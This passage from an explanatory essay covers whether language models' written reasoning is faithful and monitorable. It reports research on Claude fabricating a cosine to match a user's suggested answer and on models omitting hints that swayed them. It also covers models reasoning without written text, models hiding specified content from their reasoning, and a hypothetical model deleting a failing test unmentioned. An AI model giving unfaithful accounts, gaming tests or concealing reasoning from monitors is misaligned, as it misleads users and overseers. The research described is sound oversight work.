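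Some of the evidence about Claude comes from a task that doesn't look like addition. The model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To get the year, it had to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal started, which gives 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model changed the year to 1998. Their account had predicted that the last digit would become 8, so the test could have proved it wrong.

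### A square root and two cosines

The model's explanation that it carried the 1 came after its answer, so the explanation could not have helped it reach 95. A chain of thought comes before the answer and may contribute to it. Lindsey and colleagues examined three chains of thought, all about arithmetic.

In the first case, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The researchers found that it worked out the square root of 64, as its text indicated. In the second case, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a calculation and thought the model was guessing, but they could not rule out that their method had missed one.

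In the third, the model needed the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5 in the next step, so it worked backward to find a value that would lead to the user's answer:

4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

The model then wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new answer. But in the square root problem, changing the suggestion made no lasting difference, and the model still found that the root of 64 was 8.

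These cases show that a chain of thought can be accurate or inaccurate, but not how common each is. The researchers chose examples where their method had worked, and they estimate that it gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the questions they tried. They also had a clear idea of what they might find in these three cases, which investigators normally don't. They couldn't explain why the model used the suggested answer. They still thought the problem was serious enough that relying on written reasoning might not be acceptable in medicine.

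### Leaving out the hint

Researchers can test many more cases if they don't look inside the model. They add a misleading hint to a question and see whether it influences the answer. If it does, an accurate account of the reasoning should mention the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a study of this kind with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. These models write a long passage of reasoning, called the "thinking" text, and then a separate answer for the user. The hints influenced the models in 10,506 cases.

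| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the thinking text | 55.4% |
| In both the thinking text and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A user who read only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. A user who also read the thinking text would still have found none in about 1,240 of them. Because the results varied widely by model and type of hint, readers can infer little about any one model from a single average. For some combinations, the answers almost never acknowledged the hint.

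An answer is shorter than the reasoning before it, so it has to leave something out. Paris's advisor for Lisp programmers also left out true reasons when it selected one that the user cared about. But in the hint experiment, the models often left out the hint that had influenced them towards a wrong answer, which is what a user deciding whether to believe them would most want to know. The scoring was also lenient, because a model that mentioned the hint but misstated how much it mattered would still count as having acknowledged it.

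Written reasoning can also go wrong when the prompt contains no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines answers that models reached through plainly illogical steps without admitting it. To test whether the models could recognise these steps as illogical, the researchers asked each model to check its own reasoning in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step in all 13 questions where people had confirmed an illogical one, DeepSeek V3 in one of three, and Qwen 72B in three of ten.

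The researchers concluded that the strongest models are aware of their errors. The result for Sonnet is weaker than it looks, because the model also flagged steps in 40 questions where people had not confirmed a shortcut, out of 69 altogether. It may simply have flagged steps too readily. Even a model that reliably recognises an illogical step afterwards may not have used that ability while writing.

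### Reasoning that never gets written

A chain of thought is most informative when the model can't solve the problem without it, because then at least some of the intermediate results have to appear in the text. In 2026, models became much better at solving problems without writing anything down.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested this with mathematics problems. According to a December 2026 news report by Ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes or less.

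AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the abstract of the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

Part of the reason seems to be that models are getting better at predicting text. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. A model that gives each of those tokens a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and raising each probability to 1/2 lowers the perplexity to 2. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, reports that lower perplexity in the initial stage of training improves reasoning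 without written text, as do some changes to a model's design. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with better reasoning of this kind.

Developers face an awkward choice because better text prediction, one of their main goals, also makes written reasoning less necessary.

Instructions may also partly determine how a model words its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what their reasoning contained. By December, according to Ifeng, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this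 in ordinary use.

None of these experiments directly measured whether the text models normally write is accurate. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out accurately when allowed to. Wang and colleagues call their two measures, reasoning without text and control over the text, "imperfect proxies" for how well people can monitor a model. But they expect that monitoring models through their written reasoning will become harder as models become more capable.

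### Incomplete text as evidence

Some researchers think faithfulness is the wrong test for a chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that establishing faithfulness "is not necessary for most practical purposes". It proposes measuring monitorability instead, which is how well people can identify particular properties of a model's actions, such as whether those actions will cause harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term similarly but includes all available evidence, such as the system's actions and outputs.

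Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a program, and the model's written reasoning includes a plan to delete a test that keeps failing. The programmer then has a good reason to inspect the changes, even if the reasoning leaves out nearly everything else the model did. To be useful, the reasoning only has to point to something the programmer can check. If it mentions no such plan, the programmer has learned much less, because the model could have deleted the test without writing about it.

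The evidence supports using a model's written reasoning to monitor it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually more informative. Leading models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, also recommends using chains of thought alongside other safety methods. It warns that their usefulness may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

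Developers may be able to improve the text through training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its own output. They use a quantity called mutual information, which is the amount by which reading the reasoning C reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty after reading it. The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because training had shortened it, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not degraded in this way.

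Reasoning can be highly informative in this sense without being faithful. Anyone who reads the schoolbook account of 36 + 59 can tell that the answer will be 95, but the model did not calculate it that way. This may not matter to someone who only wants warning of a harmful response. But a physician who wants to know whether a model considered a child's age can't learn that from reasoning that only makes the recommendation predictable.

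### Testing whether an explanation is true

Jacovi and Goldberg observed that faithfulness is far easier to disprove than to prove. For example, a researcher can delete the words that an explanation marks as most important and see whether the model's decision changes. If it never does, the explanation was probably wrong about those words. If it does, the explanation has passed one test, but the model may treat other inputs differently, and nobody can test them all.

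They also thought researchers would always find some failures, because an explanation that people can read has to simplify the model's calculation and so will be wrong about some inputs. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on what kinds of input, instead of whether it is faithful or not. A method might be good enough for explaining judgements of film reviews but not answers to general questions.

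An explanation must also be able to fail the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about natural-language explanations of what happens inside a model. It cites earlier work in which some explanation methods gave the same output even after researchers replaced the model's learned numbers with random ones. Those explanations might have looked sensible, but they could not have been about what the model had learned. The paper argues for deriving predictions from an explanation and checking them by changing something inside the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the journal *Polymer*.

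The experiments with hints can show that a model left out something that influenced its answer. When a model does mention the hint, they can't show that the rest of its reasoning is accurate. Internal tests can confirm that a particular path contributed to an answer, but they can't rule out other paths, and there was another path in the Dallas example.

A hospital could use both kinds of test on a model that recommends antibiotics. It could change a patient's age or allergies, see which recommendations changed, and count how often the model's explanation mentioned the fact that caused the change. If the explanations nearly always did, physicians would have good reason to rely on them for similar patients. They would have much less reason to do so for a patient with an unusual infection that the tests had not covered, or after the developer replaced the model with a new version.
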